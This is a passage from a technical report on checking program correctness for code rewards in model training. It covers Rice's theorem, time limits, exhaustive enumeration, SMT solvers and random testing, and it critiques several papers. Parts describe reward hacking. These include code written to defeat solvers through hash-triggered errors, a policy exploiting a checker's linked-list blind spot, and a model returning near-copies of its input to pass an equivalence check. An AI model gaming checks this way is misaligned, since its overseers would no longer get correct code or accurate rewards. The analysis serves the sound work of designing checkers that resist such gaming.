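A complete checker, by contrast, has to accept `contrary_count`, and accepting it makes the program wrong. Rice's theorem thus forces every checker to reject some correct programs, accept some wrong ones, or both, but the designer can choose which error to allow. A designer who is willing to reject some correct programs can avoid accepting any wrong ones.

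*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies the same construction to a gate that decides whether a proposed new version of an AI agent is better than the old one. It builds a candidate that is "good if rejected and bad if accepted" and calls this "the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking". The comparison is misleading for a sound gate, because a hack earns reward for bad work and this candidate is rejected despite being good. Training with a sound code reward would give a model no reason to write such programs.

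The paper also proves that no algorithm can always find an improvement in a generator that contains at least one, even if the algorithm can read the generator's code. So choosing one good program from many candidates looks easier, but it does not avoid the problem in general.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) gives a version that works even if the checker uses randomness or sometimes fails to halt. The checker either abstains or states whether a program halts on every input, and it is "accurate" if it never makes a false statement. The counterexample is a program that takes two inputs, a program P and a record of the checker's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, the program runs P on those two inputs and returns P's output with "Not" in front. Otherwise it returns 0.

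If the checker is accurate, this program always halts, because it runs P only after a correct verdict that P halts. But the checker can never return the verdict that this program always halts. If it did, a genuine record of that verdict would exist. Given its own text and that record, the program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible because no output equals itself with an extra word.

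So anyone who trusts the checker can prove in a few lines something the checker can never confirm. Likewise, a designer who knows that the checker is sound can prove `contrary_count` correct, but the checker still rejects it. Adding that proof to the checker would not help, because the proof assumes that the checker rejects the program.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and as good at reasoning as a human at the same time. Their conclusion depends on a demanding definition, under which a system falls short of human reasoning if a human can provably solve even one problem that it cannot. This limit matters little for a code reward, since nobody needs a bit-counting program that calls its own checker.

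### Programs of limited length

A common and correct reply to Rice's theorem is that a model's outputs have limited length. The theorem is about all programs, and any question about a finite set of them is decidable. If no program is longer than N bits, there are at most 2^(N+1) − 1 of them, and a table with one correct verdict for each would be an exact checker.

But nobody could build the table. For programs of up to 100 characters, or 800 bits, it would have about 10²⁴¹ entries, and there is no general method for filling them in. Another checker might be smaller than the table, but `contrary_count` sets a minimum size. `contrary_count` consists of the checker plus a fixed c bits of other code. If the checker is no longer than N − c bits, `contrary_count` fits within N bits and the checker misjudges it. An exact checker for all programs up to N bits must therefore be longer than N − c bits,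 which makes it at least roughly as long as the longest program it has to judge.

About N bits are also enough to answer the simpler question of whether a program without input halts, for every program up to N bits long. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) explains the method. The number of these programs that halt takes about N bits to write down. Given that number, one can run all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will.

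This method is no use in practice, because nobody knows the number for large N and the method has to wait for the slowest program that halts. *Physical unknowables* points out that no computable function of N can bound this wait, since such a bound would solve the halting problem. Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, notes that the longest running time for programs up to n bits grows essentially like the largest number such a program can output. Both quantities are versions of the "busy beaver" function, which outgrows every computable function.

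Correctness on every input needs far more than N bits. We can show this with Ω, the probability that a program halts if its bits are chosen at random. Gregory Chaitin, who defined Ω, proved that no program much shorter than k bits can print the first k bits of Ω. A computer can produce better and better estimates of Ω by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine when a given bit has stopped changing. For each i, we can write a program that, on input n, goes through the estimates from the nth onwards until it finds one whose ith bit is 1, and then returns `count_ones(n)`.

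If the ith bit of Ω is 1, the search always succeeds and the program is a correct bit counter. If the bit is 0, the estimates eventually settle on 0 and the search runs forever on large inputs. An exact checker would therefore reveal the ith bit. In a language that stores numbers compactly, the program for i is only about log₂ i bits longer than some fixed size, so the programs up to N bits include one for each of roughly the first 2^(N−c) bits of Ω, for some constant c. An exact checker for all of them must therefore be about 2^(N−c) bits long, so it can't be dramatically smaller than the table.

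The undecidability theorem therefore no longer applies when program length is limited, but an exact checker is no more practical. However, a policy writes only a tiny fraction of the programs that fit within the limit, and a checker could be right about all of those without being exact.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses program length to argue for a different limit. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an input, an AI system's output and the rule the output should obey as one string x, and writes P(x) if the output obeys the rule. The theorem is that, for large enough n, a sound formal system cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. If it could, a short program could search through the proofs and print such an x, contradicting K(x) > n.

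That proof is fine, but Hasan then claims that no formal system can certify every case of high complexity that obeys the rule. This doesn't follow, because the part that can't be proved is K(x) > n, and P(x) on its own may be easy to prove. If the rule is "the output is the number of 1 bits in the input", running `count_ones` proves any true case, however complex the input. The result also concerns single inputs and outputs, which a test can often check, so it adds nothing to the limit on checking whole programs.

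### Soundness, completeness and speed

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for checking whether an AI system is aligned can be sound, complete and tractable, though any two of these are possible. A procedure is tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal argues that a sound and complete checker can't be tractable because checking alignment is NP-hard for ordinary neural networks (so no fast general method exists unless P = NP) and undecidable for systems that can perform any computation. A sound and tractable checker can't be complete because it has time for only finitely many queries, and an aligned system and a misaligned one may answer all of them identically.

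The argument about queries assumes that the checker can only query the system, but Agarwal's own definitions give the checker the system itself. The assumption fails in the paper's main example, a family of systems with one parameter θ between 0 and 1. Each system outputs 1 when its input is above θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal claims that no checker can distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 without a query between those values. But a checker can do this by reading θ and comparing it with 0.05, and such a checker is sound, complete and fast. Even a checker that can't read θ needs only one query, at 0.05, to tell these two systems apart.

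The argument is sound for a code reward based only on tests, where it amounts to the earlier point about lookup tables. It does not apply to a checker that reads the program, because a proof like the one for `count_ones` needs no queries.

Agarwal also tested the claim on a small network trained to output at least 0.5 across a square region. The checking method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges of values through the network to find a guaranteed minimum output. It certified up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive at 64% and above. Agarwal presents this as the gap the query argument predicts, but the method reads the network's weights, so loose bounds are a better explanation. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may not hold across the whole region. If it doesn't, withholding a certificate for the whole region would be correct.

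No checker for programs in a general-purpose language such as Python is both sound and complete, however long it runs. The claim that a checker can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed therefore fails for these programs. Agarwal's sound and complete checkers are solvers for networks with bounded inputs. For Python programs, giving up speed gains nothing, so the choice is between soundness and completeness. Text matching is sound and fast, and accepting every program is complete and fast. Agarwal notes that deployed language models fall outside Rice's theorem because they have fixed context windows and finite precision, but this does not apply to the language they write programs in.

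Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches a similar trilemma from Rice's theorem and related results in logic, without assuming that the checker can only make queries. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that, for systems that keep modifying themselves, any checking scheme with limited resources that never rejects correct evidence will certify some sequence of systems at every stage even though they keep violating the property. The condition that the scheme never rejects correct evidence allows these false acceptances. Gumbau Mezquita writes that schemes without this condition "fail even more directly", but for a code reward that failure is a false rejection, and a sound checker's guarantee that T is at least R still holds.

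The paper also notes that an algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds for a single machine with fixed memory, though the computation may be enormous. But no algorithm can decide whether the property holds for finite machines of every size.

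## What a time limit and a finite input set each change

In practice, a code reward runs each program for a limited time on a limited number of inputs. Sometimes these limits are part of the task. A specification may cover only the integers from 0 to 255, or it may require an answer within a certain number of steps, so that a right answer given too late counts as wrong. Each limit removes a different obstacle to deciding correctness, and correctness is decidable only when both apply.

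Some time limits in this section grow with the length of the input, for example 1,000 × (L + 1)² steps for an integer with L binary digits. A procedure "confirms" correct programs if it eventually accepts every correct program and never accepts a wrong one, though it may run forever on wrong ones. A procedure "exposes" wrong programs if it eventually rejects every wrong program and never rejects a correct one. If a task has both procedures, running them side by side gives an exact checker, because one of the two must stop.

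| Allowed inputs | No time limit in the specification | Time limit in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many | No procedure confirms every correct program, and none exposes every wrong one | Testing exposes every wrong program, but no procedure confirms every correct one |
| Finitely many | Running confirms every correct program, but no procedure exposes every wrong one | Decidable |

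The proofs assume that programs are deterministic and that an algorithm can check whether a given output is permitted. For bit counting, the algorithm can run `count_ones`.

### Finitely many inputs

If the allowed inputs are the integers from 0 to 255 and each answer must come within a million steps, we can determine whether the program is correct by running it on all 256 inputs, which takes at most 256 million steps. The same method works for any finite input set with a time limit, but it can take too long to be practical. A program that accepts any non-negative integer below 2⁶⁴, for example, has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ inputs to test.

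Without a time limit, a procedure can still run the program on all 256 inputs and wait. If the program is correct, every run eventually stops with the right output, which confirms that the program is correct. A wrong output also shows up eventually, but waiting can't show that a run will never stop.

If programs have no time limit, no procedure can expose every wrong program without also rejecting some correct ones, even when 0 is the only allowed input. The program `t` from the proof of Rice's theorem runs M before it counts, so it is correct exactly when M halts. A procedure that exposed every wrong program would eventually reject `t` if M runs forever, and running M would eventually show if it halts. Doing both at the same time would solve the halting problem.

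A checker has to stop, so it needs its own time limit. A checker that runs a program on every allowed input, and rejects it if it takes too long, is sound because it accepts only programs that give a right answer for each input. It is incomplete because it also rejects correct programs that are slow.

### Infinitely many inputs and no time limit

When running time is unlimited and the input set is infinite, `t` still shows that no procedure can expose every wrong program. The earlier proof's program, which loops forever on large inputs if M halts, shows that no procedure can confirm every correct program either.

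Logicians grade such questions with the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts them by the "for every" and "there is" in their definitions. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ₃⁰-Complete*, gives an introduction aimed at programmers. Three examples cover what the table needs:

- "M halts" means that there is a number of steps after which M has stopped. A procedure can search for that number, so it can confirm a yes. This class is called Σ₁.
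- "The program answers correctly within the time limit" means that for every input, the output after the allowed number of steps is right. A procedure can search for an exception, so it can confirm a no. This class is called Π₁.
- "The program is correct", with no time limit, means that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped with the right output. This puts a "there is" inside a "for every", and the class is called Π₂, part of the second level.

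Kim notes that verifying that a program halts and meets its specification on all inputs is Π₂-complete. This means that an algorithm can translate every other question in the class Π₂ into this one, so no question in the class is harder. The problem is Π₂-complete even when the specification is only to count the 1 bits in n. Given any program F, we can write a new one that runs F on n, ignores the result and returns `count_ones(n)`. The new program is correct exactly when F halts on every input, and deciding whether a program halts on every input is a standard Π₂-complete problem. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, uses the same construction, with a constant 0 in place of the count, to prove that program equivalence is Π₂-complete.

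Deciding whether a program is a correct bit counter is harder than the halting problem. Even with a device that instantly answered any halting question, no procedure could confirm every correct bit counter. A procedure could use the device to expose every wrong one by checking, for each input in turn, whether the program halts. If the program doesn't halt, it is wrong. If it does, the procedure can safely run it and compare the output with the correct count.

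Limiting the inputs also makes it easier to find out whether a task has a solution. Kim proves that deciding whether some program in a given grammar meets a specification is Σ₃-complete, one level higher again, because the question becomes "is there a program such that for every input there is a number of steps...". If the specification is a finite set of examples, the question drops to Σ₁, so a search that tries more and more programs for longer and longer will find a solution if there is one.

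### Infinitely many inputs and a time limit

A time limit ensures that every test finishes. A procedure can run the program on 0, 1, 2 and so on, each for the allowed number of steps, and reject it at the first wrong or late answer. Every wrong program fails on some input, so the procedure eventually rejects it.

It might seem that if a program always halts quickly, some algorithm should be able to tell whether it is correct. The following program shows otherwise:

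```python
def late_error(n):
    bits = n.bit_length()
    if halts_within(M, bits):       # simulate M for at most `bits` steps
        return count_ones(n) + 1    # wrong
    return count_ones(n)            # right
```

`late_error` returns the right count on every input exactly when M never halts. If M halts after s steps, `late_error` is wrong on every integer with s or more binary digits, starting with 2^(s−1). When s is 65, for instance, the first error is at 2⁶⁴, where `count_64` also first fails.

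It is also fast. For an integer with L binary digits, `count_ones` makes L passes over a number of at most L digits, which takes on the order of L² basic operations, and the simulation adds L steps of M. A large M is slower to simulate, so a tight time limit may allow fewer than L steps. The argument still holds as long as the number of simulated steps keeps growing as the inputs get longer.

A procedure that confirmed every correct program would therefore eventually accept `late_error` whenever M never halts. Running M alongside that procedure would again solve the halting problem. The same proof applies even if the submitted program is known to keep to the time limit, so using a language in which every program halts does not by itself make correctness decidable.

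If M is the earlier search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, `late_error` is correct exactly when the conjecture is true. Testing it on every integer below a million simulates at most 20 steps of the search, because those integers have at most 20 binary digits. One test on a million-digit binary number simulates a million steps, so it checks far more of the search than all the shorter tests together. But simulating a trillion steps would require a 125-gigabyte input.

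A checker that runs a fixed set of tests, and gives each one the full time that the specification allows, is complete, since a correct program passes every test. It is not sound, and adding tests cannot make it sound. There is also no formula for how many tests are enough. Such a formula would take a program's text and compute an input by which the program must fail if it is incorrect. Testing every input up to that point would then decide whether the program is correct, which is impossible because correctness is undecidable.

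Comparing two fast programs is no easier than checking one against a formula. Ianovski, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Complexity of equivalence relations and preorders from computability theory*, consider programs with a built-in clock, a counter that goes down at every step and stops the program when it reaches zero. They prove that the problem of determining whether two such programs compute the same function is Π₁-complete, even when the clock allows only quadratic time. Part of the proof pads each input with extra digits until the clock allows enough steps for a slow computation, much as `late_error` runs M for longer on longer inputs.

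### Why this case needs its own proof

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a specification with a time limit, because running time is not a semantic property. For example, the program that first counts down from n² computes the same function as `count_ones` but exceeds a limit of 1,000 × (L + 1)² steps.

Rice's theorem does not hold when restricted to programs that always halt. Matos points out that it is false for primitive recursive functions, which are those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they begin. For example, "returns 0 on input 0" is a non-trivial semantic property of such programs, and anyone can decide it by running the program once on that input.

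Some decidable properties of this kind depend on infinitely many outputs. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) gives an example that uses a numbering of all the programs in an always-halting language and a computable function h that never decreases and grows without bound. A function has the property if, for every k, some program numbered h(k) or lower agrees with it on the first k inputs. Program number i agrees with itself on every input, so the condition holds whenever h(k) is at least i. A checker can settle the finitely many remaining values of k by running programs, since every program halts. Correctness for bit counting is not decidable in this way, but proving this takes a construction like `late_error`.

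Checking whether a program stays within a time limit can be undecidable even if its outputs are ignored. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Gajser, 2013) shows that for Turing machines with several tapes, this question is undecidable exactly when the limit allows at least n + 1 steps on inputs of every length n. The proof builds a machine that simulates another machine for about as many steps as its own input is long, then loops forever if the simulated machine has halted. If the limit is below n + 1 for some length n, a machine that obeys it has too little time to detect the end of an input of that length. It therefore reads no further on longer inputs, so finitely many runs are enough to decide whether a machine obeys the limit.

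If a specification requires a program to count the 1s in the binary form of any integer within a fixed limit of three seconds, no program can meet it. Every binary digit affects the count, and no program can read a long enough integer in that time. A checker that rejects every program would therefore always be right. A useful time limit for infinitely many inputs has to grow with the size of the input.

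### Limits in the specification and limits in the checker

The ten-test checker wrongly rejects the countdown program because the checker has a time limit and the specification doesn't. Suppose the specification allowed only 1,000 × (L + 1)² steps, where L is the number of binary digits in the input. The input 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, so a program would get 441,000 steps, and the countdown needs a trillion. The countdown program would then be incorrect, and the checker would be right to reject it. `count_ones` needs only 20 passes on that input, so it would still be correct.

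So the false rejections come from the checker using a stricter time limit than the specification, or using one when the specification has none. When the specification has no limit, waiting longer reduces the false rejections but cannot remove them all, because no computable waiting time is long enough for every program that halts.

Rejecting a program when it times out at least causes no false acceptances. A checker that skipped unfinished tests would wrongly accept a version of `count_ones` without its shift, which returns only on input 0.

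I would put the time limit in the specification and state it in the task. Hardly anyone wants a bit counter that starts by counting down from n², so marking one wrong does little harm. Steps are a better unit than seconds, because a program close to a limit in seconds may pass on one machine and fail on a busier one. Programming competition problems usually set both a time limit and a range for the inputs, which makes correctness decidable, though running every allowed input is rarely feasible.

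### The Rice–Shapiro theorem

Both results for specifications without a time limit follow from the Rice–Shapiro theorem. It concerns semantic properties that some procedure can confirm, even if no algorithm can decide them. If a program has such a property, some finite list of its inputs and outputs guarantees it, so any other program that gives the same outputs on those inputs also has the property, whatever it does on other inputs.

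If the allowed inputs are the integers 0 to 255, a program that matches all 256 input-output pairs is correct. No finite list of pairs is enough when the specification covers all non-negative integers, because a lookup table can match the whole list and still be wrong on other inputs. The theorem shows that no procedure can confirm every correct program in that case.

The theorem also explains why no procedure can identify every wrong program, even when the input set is finite. A program that loops forever on every input is wrong and has no outputs. If such a procedure existed, the list that guarantees this program is wrong would have to be empty. Every program matches an empty list, so `count_ones`, which is correct, would have to be wrong too.

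Under a time limit, a program is wrong if it fails to give a right answer on some input within the allowed number of steps, so a single run can expose it. The Rice–Shapiro theorem does not cover such a limit, because the limit is not semantic, but Hoyrup proves a counterpart for languages in which every program halts. If a procedure can confirm a property of a function by reading a program for it, another procedure can confirm that property from the function's outputs and an upper limit on the program's length. The second procedure lists all programs up to that length. It keeps crossing off programs whose outputs differ from the observed ones and running the first procedure on the others, until it has crossed off or confirmed every program.

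Both theorems apply only to procedures that treat all programs for the same function alike, so they don't rule out a checker learning more from reading code than from testing it. The text-matching checker treats such programs differently, and it can confirm that `count_ones` is correct on infinitely many inputs without running it. A checker that requires a proof can do the same.

### The objection that real computers are finite

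People often object that the halting problem does not arise on real computers because their memory is finite, and logically they are right. A deterministic machine with k bits of memory has 2ᵏ possible states. If it is still running after 2ᵏ steps, it has repeated a state and will cycle forever. A fixed memory also has room for only finitely many inputs. Every task on such a machine therefore belongs in the decidable cell of the table.

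But one kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, which gives 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. At a billion steps per second, the checker could have to wait about 10²⁴⁵⁷ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The checker would also need another kilobyte to count the steps, so a machine couldn't use this method on programs that fill its memory.

Checking for repeated states catches some infinite loops early. If `count_ones` runs without its shift on the input 2, neither n nor the total changes, so the state repeats after one pass. But on the input 1, the total goes up by one on every pass, so in Python, where integers can grow without limit, no state ever repeats. On a machine that keeps the total in 64 bits and wraps round to zero, the first repeat comes after 2⁶⁴ passes, which takes about 585 years at a billion passes per second.

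A faster general method is unlikely to exist. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study whether a small neural network that repeatedly processes its own output can ever get from some starting point in one region to another region. With no limit on the number of repetitions, this question is undecidable. With a limit written in binary, it is decidable but NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can answer it in time polynomial in the length of the question. A limit of 2⁸¹⁹² takes only 8,193 binary digits to write, so a short question can require an enormous computation. If the limit is written in unary, with one mark per repetition, the question is NP-complete.

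The objection also changes the task, because a bit counter that is right on every input that fits in one kilobyte may still fail on a two-kilobyte input. If the program must be right on machines of every size, the specification again covers infinitely many inputs, and correctness is undecidable with or without a time limit that grows with the input.

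## Checking a finite domain by enumeration, solvers and sampling

A finite input set and a time limit make correctness decidable, but running the program on every input can take seconds or centuries, depending mostly on how many bits the input has. If it takes too long, a solver can sometimes determine whether the program is correct by analyzing the code. If the solver fails, testing on random inputs can at least give a probable upper bound on how often the program is wrong.

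### Running every input

At a billion runs a second, trying all 2³² values of one 32-bit input takes about 4.3 seconds. Trying every value of one 64-bit input, or every pair of values for two 32-bit inputs, takes about 585 years. Each extra bit doubles the time. A thousand machines would cut 585 years to about seven months, but ten more bits of input would cancel that speedup.

A billion runs a second is realistic only for short compiled functions on several processor cores. If a Python function runs a million times a second, testing it on every 32-bit input takes 72 minutes, and testing a GRPO group of 16 programs for one task takes 19 hours. Most wrong programs fail early, so in practice only correct and nearly correct ones take the full 72 minutes each.

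Enumeration is exact as long as the program always returns the same output for the same input. A program that keeps a counter between calls could answer correctly for the first 2³² calls and wrongly afterwards. Starting a new process for each input would prevent this, but at a millisecond per process the 32-bit domain would take 50 days. It is faster to forbid submissions from using global variables, clocks and files. For fast functions with up to about 32 bits of input in total, there is little reason to use any method other than enumeration.

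### Asking a solver for a difference

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". It either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver accepts formulas that can also include fixed-width integers, arithmetic and arrays. It usually handles fixed-width integers by bit-blasting, which replaces each operation with a Boolean circuit that computes it, and then passes the result to a SAT solver.

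To compare programs P and Q, one asks a solver for an input x for which P(x) ≠ Q(x). If it finds one, anyone can confirm the difference by running both programs on x. If it proves that none exists, the programs agree on every input.

Here is a bit counter for 32-bit integers that has no loop:

```python
def count_32(n):
    n = (n & 0x55555555) + ((n >> 1) & 0x55555555)
    n = (n & 0x33333333) + ((n >> 2) & 0x33333333)
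    n = (n & 0x0F0F0F0F) + ((n >> 4) & 0x0F0F0F0F)
    n = (n & 0x00FF00FF) + ((n >> 8) & 0x00FF00FF)
    return (n & 0xFFFF) + ((n >> 16) & 0xFFFF)
```

The first line adds neighbouring bits, so each pair of bits holds the number of 1s that were in it. The later lines add these counts over groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 bits. For 13 (binary 1101), the first line gives 1001 (two 1s in the left pair, one in the right), the second gives 11, which is 3, and the rest change nothing.

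To compare this with `count_ones`, we have to write the loop as equations. Let nᵢ and tᵢ be the values of `n` and `total` after i passes, with n₀ = x and t₀ = 0. For each i from 0 to 31:

tᵢ₊₁ = tᵢ + (nᵢ & 1)
nᵢ₊₁ = nᵢ >> 1

Once `n` is zero, another pass changes nothing, so the equations also describe runs that end early. After 32 passes `n` is always zero, and t₃₂ is the value that `count_ones` returns. The full formula consists of these equations, five more for the lines of `count_32` with r as the result, and the condition t₃₂ ≠ r. The formula has no solution because both programs count correctly.

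Suppose a submission has `0xF` in place of `0xFFFF` in the last line. It returns a wrong count exactly when the upper or lower 16 bits are all 1s, because a half-count of 16 is 10000 in binary, which the shorter mask turns into 0. That happens on 131,071 inputs, about 0.003% of the domain, and the ten tests from the start of the report all miss the bug. The formula now has solutions, and a solver that finishes returns one, such as 65,535, for which the program returns 0 instead of 16.

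### Loops and how far to unroll them

Unrolling replaces a loop with copies of its body. For `count_ones`, 32 copies are enough because a 32-bit integer has at most 32 binary digits. For an arbitrary loop, a tool has to pick a number of copies, and many tools ignore runs that need more iterations than that.

Take the bit counter that clears the lowest 1 bit on each pass, with `n &= n - 1`. It makes one pass per 1 bit, so 16 copies cover only the inputs with at most sixteen 1s. Writing C(32, k) for the number of 32-bit integers with k 1s, their share is

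(C(32, 0) + C(32, 1) + … + C(32, 16)) / 2³² = 1/2 + C(32, 16) / 2³³ ≈ 0.57

So "no difference found" covers only 57% of inputs. A faulty version of the loop that stops after 20 passes, whether or not it has finished, would get the same verdict, although it is wrong on 5.5% of all 32-bit inputs. A hundred random tests would catch it more than 99% of the time.

To fix this, the checker can also use the solver to look for an input that would make the loop continue after the last copy. With 16 copies, one such input is 131,071, which has seventeen 1s in binary. With 32 copies, the solver can prove that no such input exists, so the first verdict covers every input. A checker that accepts only after both proofs is sound. If the specification limits the number of steps, the checker can copy the loop up to that limit, and any run that exceeds it violates the specification.

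Some programs can't practically be unrolled far enough. No number of copies of the loop body is enough for `count_ones` without its shift, and the program that first counts down from n² would need about 2⁶⁴ copies.

### Code that defeats solvers

A solver avoids trying the inputs one by one, but in the worst case it may do little better. Deciding whether two loop-free circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short proof that is quick to check, in this case an input on which the circuits differ. "Complete" means that every other question in the class translates into this one. A formula has no solution exactly when its circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0, so a fast method for checking equivalence would also solve SAT quickly. No such method exists unless P = NP.

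Anyone designing a code reward needs to know which programs are hard to check in practice, and compilers provide the best evidence. A compiler rewrites code to make it faster, and a translation validator checks that each rewrite preserved the meaning. In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) presented a validator for LLVM, the compiler framework behind many C and C++ compilers. They ran it on LLVM's own unit tests and reported 47 new bugs.

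Alive2 checks a one-way relation called refinement. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change the meaning of code in ways that the language allows. Wherever the original code has a defined result, the new code must give the same one, and elsewhere it has more freedom. For example, a compiler can't always replace a loop that adds x to a total n times with x × n. When n is 0, the loop never uses x but the multiplication does, so the replacement is wrong if x has no defined value.

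In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Alive2 two hours to check each of 60 loop-free rewrites with fixed-width integers, half of them valid.

| Rewrites | Alive2 settled | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 valid, chosen as easy | 15 | under a second each |
| 15 valid, chosen as hard | 5 | median of about 16 minutes |
| 30 invalid, half of them chosen as hard | 29 | median of 0.1 seconds, longest 17 minutes |

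These are not general success rates, because "easy" meant that Alive2 could settle the case within its usual ten seconds, and the hard cases were expected to take longer. They do show that solving times vary widely. Finding a difference is usually quick, while proving that there is none takes either under a second or, quite often, more than two hours. According to Liao and colleagues, the original Alive2 study found that raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of results by less than 5%.

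Multiplication and division cause much of the trouble. For example, Alive2 failed to settle in two hours whether (x / y) · y ≤ x for 32-bit integers, where the division rounds down. The claim is true by simple arithmetic, but bit-blasting turns the division and the multiplication into two large circuits, and nothing in them shows that one operation nearly undoes the other. Wider integers and longer code also make the formula grow.

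Pointers are another difficulty. Lee, Kim and colleagues point out in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model* that, without further information, a tool must assume that each memory operation could touch any live object, which leaves the solver with a great many cases. A bit counter avoids this problem because it uses only shifts, masks and additions, but much ordinary code uses pointers.

A program can also be deliberately written to be hard to check. Suppose it returns a wrong count whenever a cryptographic hash of n has a certain value. To find such an n, the solver would have to invert the hash, and cryptographers design hashes to make that infeasible. Enumeration would still find it if the inputs were 32-bit, but neither method would be of much use for 64-bit inputs.

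A checker must therefore reject code whenever the solver times out. If it accepts on a timeout, a policy can earn the reward by writing code the solver cannot analyse.

### Equivalence checkers for model-written code

Sharma and David (2025) make the opposite choice in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, though for a different purpose. They sample five Python programs per task and group the ones that behave alike using CrossHair, a tool that runs code on symbols instead of numbers and uses a solver to check each path. Two programs go into the same group if CrossHair finds no difference between them within ten seconds. `count_64` and `count_ones` first differ at 2⁶⁴, where `count_ones` needs 65 passes, so a search that stops before that depth puts them in the same group.

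Many groups mean that the model is uncertain. A rule that withholds answers in such cases classified programs as good or bad with 81.2% accuracy, where "good" meant passing at least 90% of the tests. That figure does not measure how often the equivalence check is wrong. The reported false positive rate of 0.01% is hard to believe, because one mistake among the benchmark's 831 problems would already be 0.12%. The 0.01 may be a fraction, which would make the rate 1%.

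*Faultless* is closer to what a code reward needs. Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2026) built it for neural decompilers, models that turn compiled code back into readable C. It uses an SMT solver to try to prove two C functions equivalent. It matches each loop in one function with a loop in the other, rather than unrolling them, and proves by induction that if the two start a pass in the same state, they finish it in the same state. This covers any number of passes, but only when the loops correspond, so Faultless would not match `count_ones` with `count_32`, which has no loop.

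To measure false rejections, Dramko and colleagues compiled C functions, ran the output through a conventional decompiler and compared the result with the original. Such pairs should be equivalent. Faultless proved 51.4% of them equivalent when the compiler did not optimise the code and 43% to 45% when it did. Faultless crashed on 17% to 22%. In a sample of 30 rejected pairs, 17 failed because of bugs in the tool or the data and nine because of limits in the method. In the other four, the decompiler had changed what the program does, so the rejection was correct.

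To measure false acceptances, the paper used 881 functions written by a decompilation model, each with unit tests. Excluding crashes, Faultless agreed with the tests 87.2% of the time. It accepted six functions that failed their tests, one of which was in fact correct. The paper reports this as fewer than 1% of cases, but the share of wrong functions accepted is more relevant for a reward. Faultless gave a verdict on 75 wrong functions that the tests exposed, and it accepted five of them, or about 7%.

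Four of the five errors have the same cause. When a loop traverses a linked list and changes each element, Faultless can miss the changes, so it treats a function that sets every element to 0 as equivalent to one that sets them all to 1. Dramko and colleagues describe how to fix this. Until someone implements the fix, a policy that came across the pattern could exploit it every time. Faultless also ignores the order of function calls, so it treats printing "a" then "b" as equivalent to printing "b" then "a".

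Faultless took under a second for 90.1% of the pairs in the first experiment, which is fast enough for training. Dramko and colleagues suggest using it in training, alongside measures of code quality.

Their last experiment shows why those other measures matter. They had GPT-5.5 clean up decompiled code. When Faultless could not prove the result equivalent to its input, they sent back the reason and let the model try again, up to three times. On unoptimised code, the share proved equivalent to the decompiled input rose from 73.5% to 92.1%, but the share proved equivalent to the original source rose only from 55.9% to 58.2%. Some corrections were real, such as restoring a missing function call. But the model also undid its own improvements, and in extreme cases returned nearly the same text it had received. Dramko and colleagues call this "reward-hacking-like". A sound checker does not prevent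 it, because a copy of the input is a correct program. Copying is also the safest way to pass an incomplete checker, which cannot prove every correct program equivalent to the input.

A language model could also judge equivalence, but it makes different mistakes. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, gave a model-based agent 20 equivalence questions, and it answered eight wrong. In one example, the agent treated two library functions as opposites because of their names. A formal check of the agent's reasoning caught six of the eight errors. The check tests whether the agent's claims support its conclusion, but not whether those claims are true of the code.

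### Random inputs

Let ε be a program's error rate, the probability that it is wrong on an input drawn at random from some distribution. The program passes m independent random tests with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is 1% for ε = 0.1% and m = 4,603. So if someone chooses a program before drawing about 4,600 inputs and sees no failure, they can say with 99% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%. The number of tests needed is the same for 32-bit and million-bit inputs, so sampling is useful when enumeration and solvers are too slow. Sampling is complete but not sound, like any set of tests that each get the full time allowed.

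Random tests often miss rare errors. The version of `count_32` with the short mask passes 4,603 random tests 87% of the time, and catching it with 99% probability takes about 151,000 tests. A program that is wrong on a single 32-bit input will almost certainly pass all the tests in either case.

The distribution of test inputs matters just as much. If every 32-bit integer is equally likely, fewer than one in 16 million is below 256. A program that is wrong on all of those small numbers, which are probably the ones people use most, passes 4,603 tests 99.97% of the time. Randomly choosing the number of binary digits, then an integer of that length, would expose the error almost immediately. For some restricted kinds of program, such as polynomials, a few random inputs can reveal any difference between two programs with high probability, but no such rule exists for general code.

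The table shows what the three methods do with four bit-counting programs when the allowed inputs are the 32-bit integers, `count_32` is the reference, and the solver finishes.

| Submitted program | Share of inputs wrong | Enumeration | Solver, 16 copies, no depth check | Solver with depth check | 4,603 random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count_ones` | none | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
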